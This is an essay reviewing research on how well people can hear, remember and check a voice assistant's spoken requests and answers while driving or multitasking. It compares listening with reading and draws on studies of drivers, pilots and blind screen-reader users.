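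Drivers show the same weakness. *High perceptual load causes inattentional blindness and deafness in drivers* found that people in a driving simulator were much less likely to notice sights and sounds, including pedestrians and a car horn, when the scene was more demanding. Drivers this busy are unlikely to notice an assistant's polite voice any more readily than a horn.

An assistant's spoken request lasts longer than a tone, though, and a driver is unlikely to miss all of a ten-second request. The tone experiments therefore don't imply that she will miss 40% of requests altogether. But a first name takes well under a second to say, so a brief lapse is enough for her to miss "Martin", and the rest of the sentence will still make sense without it.

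### A new voice halfway through

Listeners can also miss things without being particularly busy. Vitevitch, in *Change Deafness* (2003), had 24 students repeat recorded words aloud as quickly as they could. After 50 words they rested for a minute, and 12 of them then heard a different man read the remaining 50. Five of those 12 didn't notice, even when Vitevitch asked directly whether the voice had been the same throughout. None of the 12 who heard a single voice reported a change. When he repeated the experiment without the rest, 8 of 14 people missed the switch. Yet the voices were easy to tell apart, since 20 other people who heard the same word twice in quick succession recognised a change of speaker at least 90% of the time.

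The people who missed the change of voice had heard the words well enough to repeat them. They even got faster at repeating the easier words after the switch. Vitevitch concludes that they were paying attention to the words, and that noticing who was speaking would have taken extra attention.

A telephone version produced even lower detection rates. The Psychologist reports that when a second interviewer secretly took over partway through a phone interview, only 1 of 16 people noticed in one experiment and 1 of 24 in another. Nobody remarked on it during the call. People were more likely to notice when they knew the voice might change and were listening for it.

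The samples are small, and a speaker's identity is not part of the message in the way a payee's name is. Still, the people in the phone interviews were not driving or landing a plane. They missed the change because they had no reason to monitor the voice. A driver who assumes the assistant understood "Marta" similarly has little reason to monitor the name, and may listen mainly for the assistant to finish.

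### From hearing the words to remembering them

The most careful recent experiment on listening while driving is more reassuring. In *Dual-task costs of listening while driving in older and younger adults*, Bak, Arnold and colleagues (2025) tested 24 people aged 20 to 36 and 24 aged 61 to 80 in a real Audi surrounded by screens. All had normal hearing by the study's criteria. They heard sentences over a background of six people talking and had six seconds after each sentence to repeat it word for word. They did this while parked, on simulated rural roads and in a simulated city. The voice was either as loud as the background or four decibels louder.

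Driving did not significantly change how many words the younger group repeated correctly, even in the city with the quieter voice. The older group repeated fewer words correctly in the city than when parked, whichever voice they heard. On rural roads, their scores fell only with the louder voice.

Noise mattered far more than driving. By the researchers' measure of effect size, the four-decibel difference accounted for about 58% of the variation in scores and the driving for about 2%. If the worry is simply that a driver won't hear the words, turning up the volume may do more good than waiting for a red light. (The older drivers also wandered more in their lane when they listened in the city. The paper's abstract says that the younger ones did too, while its results section reports the opposite.)

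Repeating a sentence straight away is a test of hearing, however. A person can do it without considering whether the sentence is true, and can forget it a moment later. Becic and colleagues (2010), in *Driving Impairs Talking*, asked more of their participants, who told stories to a partner and heard stories from the partner while driving in a simulator. They told their own stories less accurately when driving, and they remembered less of the stories they had heard. Gary Dell, one of the researchers, said in a University of Illinois news release that with modern technology "we may be understanding one another less and less". (A researcher from Exponent, the firm that Google later hired to test Gemini in cars, also worked on the study.)

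Somebody who remembers less of a story may have understood less of it at the time or forgotten more of it since. Another simulator experiment, with 20 people, tested understanding and memory separately. The participants judged whether simple sentences made sense and, after every four, tried to recall the first word of each. Driving made them worse at both tasks. This is some evidence that driving weakens understanding as well as memory, even when the sentences are short and the listeners could presumably have repeated every word.

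### Checking sentences on a test track

A driver who has heard, understood and remembered the name still has to notice that it is the wrong one. The classic experiment on reasoning about speech while driving is by Brown, Tickner and Simmonds (1969), and *The Effects of Visual and Auditory Information Processing* (Pandeliev, 2009) describes its method. People drove around a closed track and decided whether their car would fit through gaps between obstacles. Some of the gaps were clearly too narrow. Over a hands-free headset, the drivers heard a sentence about the order of two letters, such as "B is preceded by A", followed by a pair of letters, such as "AB". They had to answer "true" or "false" depending on whether the sentence matched the pair.

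The study became famous for showing that drivers misjudged more gaps while they were on the phone, but the sentence-checking scores are more interesting for oversight. Bowditch and Groeger (2002), in *Driver distraction*, repeated the experiment and found that judging gaps made people reliably worse at checking sentences. It also made them worse at a serial addition test, in which people keep adding numbers as they arrive. This time the drivers put the driving first and judged gaps as well as they did with no other task.

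Bowditch and Groeger found little or no such effect on a third task, comparing imagined clock faces. This is odd, because judging a gap is a spatial task, and multiple resource theory predicts that the clock task should have suffered most. Robbins, Rogers and colleagues (2020) found the predicted pattern in *The effect of a secondary task on drivers’ gap acceptance*. Their drivers decided when to pull out at a simulated junction while remembering five items, either letters and digits or the positions of blocks on a screen. Remembering the items didn't make drivers pull out into smaller gaps, but their memory suffered, more for the positions than for the letters and digits.

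The two results may differ because the drivers at the junction only had to remember the letters, while those on the test track had to use what they heard. A person who is driving may remember "Martin Klein" fairly well but be much less able to work out that he is the wrong Klein. This is a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, asking drivers to repeat what an assistant said would make them look more reliable than they are.

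### The practised driver on an empty road

It is easy to accept that landing in windshear weakens a pilot's listening. The effect is less obvious for a commuter driving alone on a motorway she has used for twenty years. Steering and keeping her distance require few new decisions, so she may listen nearly as well as she would on her sofa. The results for the younger drivers, who repeated sentences as well in city traffic as when parked, support this.

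In the simulator experiment on judging sentences and recalling words, however, easy driving did as much harm as difficult driving. Being good at the main task may not help much either. In *Does working memory capacity predict cross-modally induced failures of awareness*, Kreitz (2015) found that people who did the main task better were no more likely to notice an unexpected sound, and neither were people with larger working memories. The study compared different people on a laboratory task, not one person before and after years of practice, but it still gives confident drivers reason to doubt that they are immune to inattentional deafness.

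When the road is empty, a driver can probably hear the assistant almost as well as she normally would, but it's unclear how much of her ability to reason about what it says returns. Something can also happen on the road at any moment, and she can't choose what the assistant will be saying when it does.

### The listener who pauses at a junction

A driver might sensibly stop listening at a junction and resume the conversation afterwards, and with a passenger this pause often happens without anyone asking. Pandeliev describes a study by Crundall and colleagues in which people drove their own cars while talking to a passenger, a blindfolded passenger or somebody on a hands-free phone. On more demanding roads, drivers and passengers who could see the road both slowed the conversation down, while people on the phone kept talking at the same rate. An assistant with no information about the traffic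 is in the same position as the person on the phone.

Drivers don't reliably create the pause themselves. In a study by Horrey and Lesch, which Pandeliev also describes, people drove a minivan around a track they knew well and had to do four small tasks, including making a short phone call and reading a text message. They could choose when to do each task and could pull over to do it. They did not save the tasks for the easy stretches, and they consistently started them after setting off rather than while stopped.

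Having control over the timing seems to help. In a University of Toronto thesis, Lottridge interrupted people in a driving simulator with ringing or beeping and arithmetic questions, and they handled the interruptions better when they could negotiate them. Where the pause falls also matters. If the driver puts off the whole reply until after the junction, she can hear it with her full attention. But if she stops listening after "Martin Klein", she has to remember the name while driving through the junction, and then remember that she hadn't checked it.

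### When the second task is also speech

A cook may be following the radio while an assistant reads out a shopping order, or a driver may be listening to her child talk about school while an assistant speaks. Theories that treat attention as several separate resources predict the worst interference in such cases, because both tasks use hearing and language.

*The dual system model of distraction*, a research review, describes an experiment using a scene in which two women wrapped a present and two men prepared food and drink. Half the participants had to follow the women's conversation and half the men's. Another man walked through the men's side of the room, repeating "I am a gorilla". Some listeners never noticed him. Jarrett (2012), in *Introducing 'inattentional deafness'*, compares this with the well-known film in which viewers counting basketball passes fail to see a person in a gorilla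 suit.

Busy listeners miss things in music as well as speech. The same review describes a study in which people without musical training counted drumbeats in a recording, and only one of them noticed an electric guitar solo in the last 20 seconds. More than half of those who weren't counting mentioned it. In 1953, Cherry reported that people repeating aloud what they heard in one ear mostly failed to notice that the voice in the other ear had switched from English to German. Vitevitch points out that Cherry published no figures, so the proportion who missed the switch is unknown.

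In each case, the experimenter had told people to follow something else, and the unnoticed sound had nothing to do with them. An assistant's question is addressed to the user, so she has more reason to switch her attention to it. But Murphy and colleagues found no effect of load within hearing, which suggests that easy chatter may not be much safer than a difficult discussion. The most important factor could be which voice she is following when the assistant says the name.

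### From test sentences to an assistant's request

In these experiments, second tasks do the most harm when they constantly require new decisions, such as landing in windshear or guiding two aircraft at once. Steady driving does less harm, at least to hearing. Iqbal, Ju and Horvitz (2010) varied both the difficulty of the road and the type of phone conversation for 18 people in a driving simulator, and found that the interference depended on the combination of the two. Driving through a roundabout is therefore unlikely to interfere equally with a request to skip a song and a request to approve three changes to a calendar.

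Walking can have similar effects, especially in older people. They often put keeping their balance ahead of listening, according to research that Bak and colleagues cite. None of the experiments described here involved cooking. A cook can usually stop chopping to listen, while a driver can't just stop driving, but noise from an extractor fan could easily make the cook miss more words than the chopping does.

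In some ways, laboratory experiments make listeners look worse than they would be with an assistant. Experimenters usually decide when a sound plays and don't let listeners ask to hear it again. Participants also have little reason to care about a tone or a pair of letters, whereas a driver cares where her 480 euros go. And a familiar name is easier to think about than "B is preceded by A".

But people in a sentence-checking experiment also have advantages that the driver lacks. They know that their job is to check, that some of the sentences will be false, and exactly which two things to compare. They get both within seconds, whereas she has to remember one of them. They also have to judge every sentence, so they can't let one go by because it sounded like the others.

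## Speech that cannot be reread

Suppose the driver hears every word of the assistant's request. The name "Martin Klein" takes less than a second to say, and when the assistant asks whether to go ahead, she can check the name only from memory. Someone reading the request on a screen could look at the name again while deciding. Speech does not remain available after it is spoken, a property called *transience*.

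The transience of speech is a separate problem from cognitive load and poor sound, which also make listening hard. Parking the car would lower the driver's load, and a better loudspeaker would improve the sound, but the name would still disappear as soon as the assistant had said it. A message on the car's display stays available even when the driver is too busy to read it.

Readers can slow down at an unfamiliar name, look back to see who "he" was, and skip what they already know. A listener has to take in everything in the speaker's order and at the speaker's pace. If an assistant starts with a long preamble, the listener can't skip to the important part and doesn't know when it will come.

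Some text is transient too. In *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect*, Chen, Allen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a teacher's slides, each of which replaces the last. A notification that disappears from a display after three seconds has the same drawback, while a recording that can be rewound is less transient than a live voice. Transience is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the controls a person has.

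### What working memory has to hold

*Working memory* briefly holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. If information disappears before a learner has dealt with it, she has to keep it in working memory while taking in what comes next. Education researchers call the resulting loss of learning the *transient information effect*. It occurs, for example, when a teacher gives long instructions in speech instead of writing.

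The load on working memory depends less on the number of words than on how many items a person must consider together. Chen and colleagues give the example of "(a + b)/c = d, solve for a". A beginner who only heard this problem might not understand it, because it has many parts that make sense only in relation to each other. An experienced mathematician remembers it as a single item. Similarly, "Marta's invoice" may be one item for a driver who has been meaning to pay it, while an account number is a string of separate digits.

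In experiments, whether speech works less well than text depends on the length of the explanation. *Cognitive load theory, modality of presentation and the transient information effect* (Leahy and Sweller, 2011) describes teaching 24 primary school pupils to read a temperature graph. Those who read the explanation did better than those who heard it. When the researchers shortened the explanations and taught another 64 pupils, the listeners did better. Short speech can have an advantage over text here because pupils can study the graph while they listen.

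Leahy and Sweller (2015), in *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information*, repeated the comparison with 71 boys aged 14 and 15 who were learning to read contour maps. Every lesson lasted 663 seconds. One version had nine slides averaging 52 words each, and the other split the same content across 29 slides averaging 15 words. Some boys read the words and some heard them. On a test scored out of 10, listeners averaged 2.6 and readers 5.1 with the long slides. With the short slides, both groups averaged about 5.5.

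The researchers then cut the short slides to 13 words and tested 100 boys at another school. Listeners now beat readers by 7.5 to 5.5 with the short slides. With the long ones they scored 4.1 against the readers' 5.2, a gap small enough to be chance. (The new short version was also wordier overall, at 604 words against 470 for the long one, so the two differed in more than how the text was divided.)

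The groups were small, with 14 to 28 boys in each, and the two experiments disagree on how much long speech hurts learning. But because the lessons all took the same time, the results suggest that a listener's difficulty depends on how much she must hold in memory before she can process it. The spoken lessons kept their formulas on the screen, because Leahy and Sweller considered spoken formulas completely unintelligible. A driver who hears an assistant read out an account number has no on-screen text to rely on.

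### A fourteen-second request

The contour-map lessons used a speaking rate of 120 to 150 words a minute, which is the recommended range for slide presentations. Suppose an assistant speaks at 150 words a minute, or two and a half words a second, and makes this request:

"I'll pay Martin Klein four hundred and eighty euros from your savings account on Friday and send your accountant the receipt once the payment has gone through. Shall I go ahead?"

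The 35-word request takes 14 seconds to hear. It contains five details that could be wrong, and the driver has to remember each one from when she hears it until the request ends.

| Detail | Finished after | Time to remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee (Martin Klein) | 1.6 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
| Amount (480 euros) | 3.6 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
| Account (savings) | 5.2 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
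| Day (Friday) | 6.0 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| Who gets the receipt (the accountant) | 10.4 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

The driver has to remember the payee longest, and it is probably the most expensive detail to get wrong. Slower speech would not clearly help. At 120 words a minute, she would have more time to think about each detail as she heard it, but the request would take 17.5 seconds and she would have to remember the payee for 15.5 of them.

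Instead of remembering every detail, she could compare each one with what she wanted as she hears it, and interrupt if one is wrong. But the assistant says the amount immediately after "Martin Klein", so if she spends a second wondering about the name, she may take in only part of the amount.

Most people could probably remember five familiar details for 14 seconds if they were doing nothing else. The driver also has to remember what she asked for, and decisions about traffic can interrupt her at any point. A reader whose attention lapsed could reread the sentence.

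### Catching wrong answers by ear and by eye

*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to the driver's problem. The researchers recruited 525 people online to judge answers from an assistant called Norby. Each person got 40 factual questions that people had asked Google, such as how many seasons of the television series *Marco Polo* there are, and accepted or rejected Norby's answer to each. The researchers chose the questions so that Norby was right half the time. Accepting a right answer added 15 cents to the person's bonus, accepting a wrong one subtracted 15 cents, and rejecting an answer left the bonus unchanged.

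The experiment had seven conditions, with 75 people in each. In the simplest, Norby spoke only the answer. In the others it also stated its confidence ("I am 41 percent confident"), and in most of these it added evidence from Wikipedia. The evidence was the sentence that contained the answer, the surrounding paragraph, or a sentence the researchers wrote to include more of the paragraph's information. Two conditions used text on a screen instead of speech.

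| What Norby gave | Correct judgements when heard | Correct judgements when read |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | not tested |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| The same, plus one evidence sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus a condensed summary | 71.3% | not tested |
| The same, plus an evidence paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |

With one sentence of evidence, people judged about equally well whether they heard it or read it. With a paragraph, readers scored seven points higher than listeners, on a task where guessing would score 50%, and the spoken paragraph was not reliably better than stating the confidence alone. The condensed summary took about as long to say as the evidence sentence, yet listeners did worse with it, which suggests that packing more information into a short message also hurts listeners' judgment.

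Poor sound is an unlikely explanation, because around 90% of the listeners rated the voice good or excellent. They didn't lack time either, since they typically spent 45 seconds on each question that came with a paragraph, compared with 16 seconds for readers, and could replay the audio as often as they liked. But most evidently didn't replay it, because the typical listener spent only about nine seconds beyond the length of the recording, and the paragraph answers lasted 30 to 40 seconds.

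González and colleagues also report that people accepted 40% of wrong answers when they heard only the answer and its confidence, 34% with a spoken sentence of evidence, and 30% with a paragraph on the screen. Since half the answers were wrong, we can use these rates and the accuracy scores to estimate d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, at roughly 1.0, 1.5 and 1.6. Even the best group, which had nothing else to do, accepted three in ten wrong answers.

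Rereading would not have fixed all of those errors. The same 30% of the questions often misled people, usually because the evidence made a wrong answer sound plausible. In one case, Norby gave 30 as the number of teams in baseball's National League and cited a passage about 30 teams playing in two leagues, "with 15 teams in each league". Many people accepted this answer even though the passage contained the correct one.

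All of these claims were about things most participants didn't know, so the errors were probably harder to catch than a wrong name in a request. But, as in the sentence-checking experiments, participants knew some answers would be wrong and had to judge every one.

### Where reading has an advantage

*Listening Ears or Reading Eyes* (Clinton-Lisell, 2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants and found no reliable overall difference in comprehension between reading and listening. Reading came out ahead by 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. "It is not at all cheating to listen as opposed to read," Clinton-Lisell says in *Listen Without Guilt*, a Tech & Learning article about whether audiobooks count as reading.

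Some differences within the studies fit the idea of transience. When readers set their own pace, they had an advantage over listeners of 0.13 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. When the experimenter set the pace, readers lost much of their control over the text and the advantage disappeared. The estimate then favoured listening by 0.32 standard deviations, but it was too uncertain to show that listening was better.

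The type of question mattered more. Readers and listeners did equally well on questions about what a text literally said, but readers scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on questions that required an inference, so the average reader would outscore about 64% of listeners on those questions.

Noticing that the payee is the wrong person is closer to an inference than to a literal question, because the driver has to connect the name with something the assistant didn't say. If so, she might be a little worse at it after hearing a request than after reading one, even if she understood both equally well. (Comprehension tests are about passages, though, and not about the listener's own intentions.)

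### Controllers' messages in the cockpit

Helleberg and Wickens (2003), in *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance*, tested pilots in a flight simulator and got results that went against a prediction of Wickens's own multiple resource theory. The theory predicts that busy pilots should do better with speech than with text, because a pilot, like a driver, has to look away from something important to read.

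Fifteen flight instructors each made seven flights of about 25 minutes. Air traffic control sent them messages of two to six items, such as a heading, an altitude or a radio frequency. The messages came as synthetic speech, as text on a display, or both. The pilots read each message back aloud and carried it out while watching for other aircraft. They could ask for a message again and take notes on a clipboard. On the last flight they had to rely on speech and memory alone.

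| How the message came | Read-back errors | Average time to spot another aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3% | 30 seconds |
| Text and speech | 4% | 34 seconds |
| Speech, with notes | 10% | 38 seconds |
| Speech, without notes | 20% | 36 seconds |

Pilots also held their course, height and speed most accurately with text. Part of the reason is that pilots who heard the messages wrote them down. Writing on the clipboard took up 14% of their looking time, compared with 11% for reading the display, and each look lasted longer, so pilots who heard the messages spent less time looking outside than pilots who read them. The notes gave pilots a permanent record and probably prevented many errors, but a driver can't take notes.

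Speech also interrupted the flying. A pilot can finish a turn before reading a text message, but has to listen to a spoken one as it arrives. When messages came in both forms, pilots looked at their instruments as much as with text alone, but flew less accurately. Adding speech to text doesn't help ordinary reading much either. Clinton-Lisell (2023), in *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?*, found no reliable benefit when people read at their own pace.

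The low error rate for text overstates how well the pilots checked the messages, because they could read one aloud without considering whether it made sense. But the experiment still shows that speech makes people lose details, which they then can't check.

Other experiments found some advantages for speech. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues tested 12 pilots and found that they did modestly worse when information was displayed rather than spoken, because they had to look down to read it. But a later study, *Auditory, visual and bimodal data link displays*, found that displays with text worked better. The one small advantage of speech was that pilots kept their heads up for about three seconds more per minute. In a test of *SeeReader* (2009), a mobile document viewer, people who listened to a document while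 doing a second task understood about as much as people who read it, took the same time and did the second task better.

A driver in traffic can listen to a request, but she can't read one without taking her eyes off the road. The cockpit results are a reason to expect her to lose details from long spoken requests, but they don't justify showing those requests on a display instead while the car is moving.

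### Listeners who can go back

Blind people's use of screen readers is a good test of how much of the problem comes from the transience of speech. A *screen reader* speaks the contents of a display. Its users listen to text all day, but they can set the speed, repeat a passage and jump between headings or links with a key. Some listen at over 500 words a minute, about three times the normal rate of speech, according to a study cited in *Audo-Sight* (2026). At that speed, the 14-second request would last just over four seconds, and the listener would have to remember the payee for less than four seconds.

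These controls help, but listening is still slow. Earlier research found that blind people spend an average of 106 seconds going through search results, compared with 36 for sighted people. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite those figures in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, for which they interviewed 14 blind people about using online forums and AI tools to solve computer problems. When the important step is deep in a long AI answer, one participant said, "I can't just skim, so I listen, rewind, listen again." She also said that when an answer puts three actions in one sentence, she has forgotten the later ones by the time she finishes the first.

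Others kept notes in a text editor or on a braille device, as the pilots did on their clipboards, and found it tiring. All 14 wanted forums to mark each post with a heading so that they could jump to it. Going back is of limited use to listeners who don't know where to find what they need. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) describes a similar difficulty among blind participants, who could find labels identifying AI-generated media only by going through a whole description.

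Replay also depends on the listener suspecting that she missed something. A driver who believes she heard "Marta" has no reason to ask the assistant to repeat it. One interview participant said that warnings in forum replies sometimes come in the middle, where they don't sound like the main point, and that without close attention "I don't even realize it's a warning." Most of Norby's listeners could have replayed the long answers and apparently didn't. The pilots could ask for any message again and still got 10% of the content wrong.

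A driver who has doubts about a payment can ask a conversational assistant "Who are you paying?" and hear just the name in a second or two, which is better than rewinding the whole message. This would make speech considerably less transient for a driver who thinks to ask, but it wouldn't help one who is mistaken and confident.

### Checking an AI's work without seeing it

Blind people were early users of AI tools that describe images and operate software, so they have more experience than most people of relying on output they can't inspect. Their difficulty is only partly that speech is transient. Even if a blind person replays the description of a photograph, she can't tell whether it is accurate, because she can't compare it with the photograph. A driver who hears "Done, I've paid it" is in much the same position until she can look at her bank account.

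Background knowledge seems to help people most when they check an assistant's answers. Participants in *More Than Just Access* (2026) found checking easiest when they had such knowledge, and one caught a wrong measurement because he knew the subject, even though the tool had expressed no doubt. Without such knowledge, blind users turn to other sources or other people. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), which presents a tool for answering questions about technical documents, points out that giving the source of an answer doesn't make it practical for a blind reader to check it. Similarly, hearing "according to your email" doesn't make it practical for a driver to check the email.

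Users can also compare several answers. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) found that blind people became more sceptical when they learned how descriptions of the same image varied between AI models. They may also have doubted more of the correct descriptions. Comparing answers takes time, and people don't check everything. Research summarised in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) found that whether they check depends on the stakes, whether checking is possible and how believable the answer seems. They are therefore less likely to check an error that sounds right. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reports that some blind users regard AI as more authoritative than it is.

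When an AI takes actions as well as answering questions, the user also has to find out what it did. Blind participants in *Morae* (2025) completed 40% of tasks with an AI agent and 25% with a screen reader alone, but they had limited awareness of the agent's actions and wanted clearer confirmation that it had finished. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues had eight blind people use an agent on their own computers for three weeks. The agent ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, and carried out 52.5% of their 1,258 commands. In one failure, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. A sighted user might spot the option in a menu, but a blind user would have to go through the menus one item at a time to find it.

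Several participants kept the agent away from banking and passwords. They also wanted it to explain its plans and ask before doing anything hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." These stated preferences don't establish how many wrong actions the participants would have caught if the agent had asked.

A sighted driver is in some ways less able to catch a voice assistant's errors than a blind person who uses a screen reader. She listens at ordinary speed, has no keys for moving through a sentence and has had little practice at working by ear. Her advantage is that she can read the details once she has parked. She can then still stop a payment scheduled for Friday, but not one that has already gone through.

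## Why spoken answers are believed more readily

In several experiments, people have found an assistant's words more credible when they heard them than when they read the same words. Listeners might believe everything a little more, whether true or false, or they might be worse at telling true from false, and only the second would mean they scrutinize answers less.

A more trusting listener has a higher threshold for saying "no" to a statement, but her d′, which measures how well she tells true statements from false ones, can stay the same. If the assistant is right 98% of the time, the higher threshold could even make her judgements more accurate overall. A fall in d′ has no such benefit. Some of the experiments included no false statements, so they can't separate greater trust from a lower d′.

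### The same search results, read and heard

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, ran two online experiments in Germany, with 399 and 398 people, and published their plans in advance. Each person got six answers from an invented service called Yoursearch. Some read the answers, laid out like search results, while others heard the same words in the voice of Amazon's Alexa. The questions were about health, simple facts (such as the number of bones in the body) and what to do in situations such as meeting a wolf. Three of the six answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. After each answer, people rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it.

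Listeners gave higher average ratings than readers, 5.66 versus 5.44 in the first experiment and 5.75 versus 5.54 in the second. Errors also lowered listeners' ratings less. In the first experiment, errors lowered the average rating from 5.79 to 5.16 for readers and from 5.79 to 5.48 for listeners. In the second, ratings fell from 5.84 to 5.24 for readers and from 5.94 to 5.56 for listeners.

The two identical figures of 5.79 look like a mistake. The paper's regression puts accurate answers at about 5.73 for readers and 5.85 for listeners, which fits the overall averages better. Errors would then have lowered scores by 0.57 points in text and 0.36 in speech. The difference between these two drops is smaller than the published averages suggest, but still statistically significant.

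So listeners believed the answers more and were worse at telling those with errors from those without. Dividing each fall by the spread of the ratings gives a rough equivalent of d′, about 0.5 for readers and 0.3 for listeners in both experiments. Both figures are lower than they would be for a single person, because people use rating scales differently. Both groups were poor at spotting the errors, and readers were only somewhat better than listeners.

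Gaiser and Utz also varied whether an answer named a reputable source, such as an official authority, a less reputable one, such as a lifestyle magazine, or no source at all. Listeners found answers without a source about as credible as those from a reputable one, rating them 5.79 against 5.80 in the first experiment and 5.91 against 5.81 in the second. They did take the source into account when one was named, and in the first experiment they rated answers from a less reputable source at only 5.40. Readers rated unsourced answers lower in the first experiment but not in the second, so it isn't clear that text differs from speech in this respect.

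Voice assistants often give no source. Gaiser continued this research in a doctoral thesis at IWM. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a notice from the institute, reports that smart speaker users rarely question the answers they get. Gaiser sees some promise in functions that let users verify an answer, but only if people use them instead of accepting the first thing they hear.

### A chatbot, a voice and an encyclopaedia

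Unlike a page of search results, a voice assistant speaks and replies to the user as a person would. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of listening from the effect of conversation in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. In two experiments, 1,222 people judged short answers on subjects such as appendicitis and the sinking of the Titanic. They saw the same content as a static Wikipedia page, a video of ChatGPT typing its reply, or a video of an Alexa device speaking.

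Half the answers contained errors. People could spot some of these without knowing anything about the subject, because the answer contradicted itself. For instance, one answer advised making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they heard the answers than when they read them in the encyclopaedia. In the first experiment, people did better with typed chat than with spoken answers, and not reliably worse than with the encyclopaedia. In the second, they did worse with chat than with the encyclopaedia, and about as badly as with spoken answers. Anderl and colleagues also tried removing the brand names in the second experiment, but it made no difference.

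If typed chat can do as much harm as a voice, sound can't be the whole explanation. People may also scrutinise an answer less when it comes from something that seems to converse. However, in the chat videos ChatGPT's answer appeared gradually, as it was typed, while people could read the encyclopaedia page in any order from the start. This difference could explain part of the apparent effect of conversation.

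People rated online encyclopaedias as more trustworthy in general than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they found the same information less credible when it came from the encyclopaedia. A driver who says she doesn't trust her assistant may therefore still believe a particular answer it gives her.

### Moses on the ark

People can rate an answer as slightly less credible without rejecting it. Geipel and Keysar (2022) came closer to testing rejection in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*. They ran five experiments with 1,243 people, and in the first they asked participants to catch mistakes.

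When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah who had the ark. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. People miss the wrong name because they associate Moses with Noah, who is also a biblical figure. The driver could fail to notice that "Martin Klein" is wrong for a similar reason, since the name fits well enough into a sentence about paying an invoice from somebody called Klein.

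In this experiment, 89 people each answered 30 trivia questions, hearing half of them and reading the other half. A third of the questions contained a mistake of this kind, and people could press a button to report that the question itself was wrong. The instructions warned that such questions might appear and gave an example.

| | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions caught | 53% | 43% |
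| Sound questions wrongly rejected | 3% | 4% |
| Approximate d′ | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The listeners' extra misses were not the result of greater trust in everything, because they rejected sound questions about as rarely as readers did. This is a loss of scrutiny in the strict sense. (The d′ values come from the group averages, so they are only approximate.)

The ten-point gap appeared only among people who started with the spoken questions. Those who started with the written ones then did about as well on the spoken ones. Geipel and Keysar suggest that reading put people into an analytic frame of mind that carried over to the listening. But people getting better at catching tricks with practice would produce the same pattern. If listening lowered scores by ten points and practice raised them by ten in the second half, whatever the format, the gap would be 20 points for those who listened first and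 zero for those who read first. In that case, ten points is a fair estimate of how much listening lowers scores, but if the analytic frame of mind carried over, the real effect is larger.

In the other four experiments, each person got only one format, so order could not matter. Three of them used riddles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now second, but many people say first. In a laboratory in Chicago, 353 people solved 35% of such riddles when they read them and 25% when they heard them. An experiment in Beijing, in Chinese, also found that listening made riddles harder relative to ordinary questions. In the last experiment, 149 people judged the validity of arguments that were either invalid with a believable conclusion or valid with an unbelievable one. Readers were right 60% of the time and listeners 54%, where guessing would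 score 50%. The difference was barely statistically significant.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them wrong. At the rates in the first experiment, a person reading the requests would catch about 11 of the errors (53%), and a person listening to them would catch about 9 (43%). The reader would still miss about nine errors, and the listener would miss about two more than that.

### More belief, with no test of truth

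Two other groups of researchers found that a voice makes people respond more favourably or believe more readily, but their experiments can't show whether it makes them less discerning.

*Language modality influences risk perception* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which a total of 984 people read or heard about the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies, such as vaccine strips and a "power mat". Listeners rated the benefits further above the risks than readers did. In the third experiment, listeners rated the risk at 5.8 and the benefit at 7.1 on a nine-point scale, while readers rated them at 6.4 and 6.7. Listeners also reported liking the technologies more, which seems to account for part of the difference.

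There is no correct rating of a power mat's risk on a scale of one to nine, so nobody can say whether the readers or the listeners judged better. The results for nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food are more useful. People already knew about these technologies, and it made no difference whether the descriptions were spoken or written. A voice may therefore have little influence when the listener has already made up her mind. The driver knows Marta and has an opinion of her, but may have none about an unfamiliar garage that the assistant recommends.

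In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 American adults asked a simulated chatbot preset questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. All saw the replies as text, and some also heard them in a synthetic voice. Those who heard the voice rated the replies as more accurate, but they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall and were no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere. This suggests that a voice can make an answer seem more accurate without making people feel they can skip checking it, though what people say they would check only weakly predicts what they do.

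### Four possible explanations

The most obvious explanation is that readers can look back at a suspicious word and listeners can't. Geipel and Keysar tested this in their fourth experiment by adding a version in which people read each riddle one phrase at a time and couldn't go back. People solved 54% of the riddles when they saw ordinary text, 47% when they read phrase by phrase, and 37% when they listened. So losing the chance to reread seems to explain about seven points of the 17-point gap between reading ordinary text and listening. The other ten need another explanation. Pace may account for some of them, because people reading phrase by phrase still decided when to move on.

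Transience also can't explain why people in *Believing Anthropomorphism* found replies more accurate when they heard a voice, because they could also read the text.

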